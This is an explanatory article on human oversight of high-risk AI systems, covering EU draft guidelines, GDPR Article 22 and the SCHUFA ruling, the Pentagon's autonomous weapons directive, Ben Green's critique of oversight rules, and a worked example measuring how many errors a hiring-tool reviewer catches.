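On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. The consultation ran until 23 June, with final guidelines to follow, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's draft explains which systems count as high-risk, but not how to oversee them. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission plans further guidelines on compliance.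 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already produced its own compliance guidelines, and its *Human oversight guideline* goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

Under the draft guidelines, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if a manager signs off on the final hire. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the category depends on what the system is used for, which human involvement does not change.

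### When a human decision is really automated

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, involving a person in a decision can make a legal difference. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

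The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information about them. SCHUFA would not fully explain how it calculated its scores and argued that customers such as the bank made the decisions. The bank could say that its own staff had decided, but it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. If the court had accepted both positions, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from anyone.

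The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A decision can therefore be automated even if a person takes the final step, when an earlier score has effectively settled the result.

To check an arrangement against Article 22, an organisation has to establish whether a machine made the decision and, if so, whether an exception applies. For Article 14, the system's category is already fixed, and the organisation has to establish whether people can oversee the system effectively. A reviewer could exercise enough judgement to keep a decision from being solely automated and still miss most of the system's errors. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations that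 rely on it should check the current text.

### Human judgement in weapon systems

The US Department of Defense has a different rule for weapons. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that under this rule a person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then select and attack targets by itself, without anyone approving each strike.

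The directive relies on setting limits and getting approval in advance. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. If the military later makes substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets, the weapon needs both approvals again. Some supervised systems are exempt from this senior review, including those that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one at a time.

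The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits them after review, but people often misread it. A former official whose office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that campaigners suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. In early 2026, the Pentagon reportedly asked Anthropic to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to include fully autonomous weapons because it considered today's AI too unreliable to power them. Because the directive permits these weapons, a promise to obey existing rules would not have excluded them.

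The directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would place no limits on a military agent that broke into computer networks. Yet most of the evidence on approval comes from coding agents, which have more in common with such an agent than with a missile.

The 2023 text may not remain in force for long. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September. By law, the department must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days. A contractor should confirm which version applies before relying on the 2023 text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has backed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into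 law.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most assume abilities people don't have. Reviewers struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. They defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they may introduce their own errors or biases.

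His second point is that when an agency adopts such a policy anyway, the reviewer makes a faulty system look safe, so the agency can introduce an algorithm that the public might otherwise have rejected. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer. On this view, a reviewer who catches few errors can be worse than no reviewer, because without one the agency would have to defend the algorithm.

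Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

The best reply is that oversight can be worth having even when reviewers miss many errors, provided it is not the main reason for trusting the system. Besides the oversight required by Article 14, the AI Act has rules on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and it treats human oversight as especially relevant to risks that remain after those rules have been applied. Under the draft guidelines, adding a reviewer does not exempt a system from anything, so companies do not get the benefit that worries Green most. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) describes another purpose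 of oversight, making identifiable people accountable. A rejected applicant can ask a person to reconsider, even if that person would not have noticed the mistake without being asked.

This reply is more convincing for the AI Act than for Article 22, under which adding a reviewer can remove a protection. It also doesn't answer all of Green's argument. The developer of a hiring tool can generally assess its own compliance before selling it, so no outsider has to see evidence that reviewers catch errors. A company can still voluntarily adopt the first half of Green's proposal by testing its reviewers before relying on them.

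### A hiring tool with a 97% approval rate

Suppose a company receives 2,000 job applications a month. An AI tool recommends interviewing or rejecting each applicant, and a reviewer confirms 1,940 of the recommendations (97%) and changes the other 60. Once the high-risk rules apply, would this review count as effective oversight under Article 14?

The Act does not set an acceptable approval rate, and whether a given rate is acceptable depends on how often the tool is wrong. The reviewer changed only 60 recommendations, so they cannot have corrected more than 60 errors.

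| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations | Most the reviewer can have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | 100% |
| 10% | 200 | 30% |
| 20% | 400 | 15% |

These are upper limits. If the reviewer changed recommendations at random, they would correct only about 3% of the errors, whichever row applied.

To find out how often the tool is wrong, the company could ask experienced recruiters to judge a random 200 applications without seeing the tool's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. Suppose they disagree with the tool on 20, and the reviewer had changed six recommendations in the sample, correcting five of those 20 and introducing one new error. The reviewer then caught 25% of the tool's errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. That is poor evidence of effective oversight, although recruiters also disagree with each other, so some of the 20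 may be matters of opinion.

A random sample can also miss a serious problem. If the tool undervalues people with career breaks and they make up 5% of applicants, a sample of 200 will include only about ten of them. The Act's purpose includes protecting fundamental rights, so the company should examine extra applications from groups the tool might treat unfairly.

Some records would show only that the company had prepared for oversight. Others would show whether it works.

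| What the reviewer must be able to do | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | A training certificate | The reviewer correctly predicts which applications the tool handles badly |
| Interpret its output | An explanation beside each score | Different reviewers take the same score to mean the same thing |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | The reviewer catches wrong recommendations planted among invented applications |
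| Override it | An "override" button | Past changes took effect, and nobody penalised the reviewer for them |
| Stop it | A written procedure | In a drill, the reviewer stops the tool and staff process the waiting applications by hand |

The company should also check whether the reviewer has enough time to read each application carefully. If it allots 20 hours a month to 2,000 applications, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each. Spending four minutes on each would take about 133 hours a month, which is most of a full-time job. A schedule that makes careful reading impossible is strong evidence that oversight is ineffective, even if the reviewer is well trained.

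Which applications reach the reviewer also matters. If the tool rejected most applicants automatically and showed the reviewer only the rest, the 97% approval rate would not cover those rejections, which would probably be solely automated decisions under Article 22. Even if the reviewer sees every application, a high approval rate and 36-second reviews could support a claim that the company draws strongly on the tool's output, as in the SCHUFA case.

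If a larger test confirmed the 25% catch rate, the company could have the reviewer record a decision before seeing the recommendation, at least for applicants near the cutoff. It could also reduce the tool's role, for example by using it to sort applications by relevant experience and leaving rejections to people. Rejections would then take longer, but the company would no longer need to show that a reviewer can correct the tool's mistakes in 36 seconds.
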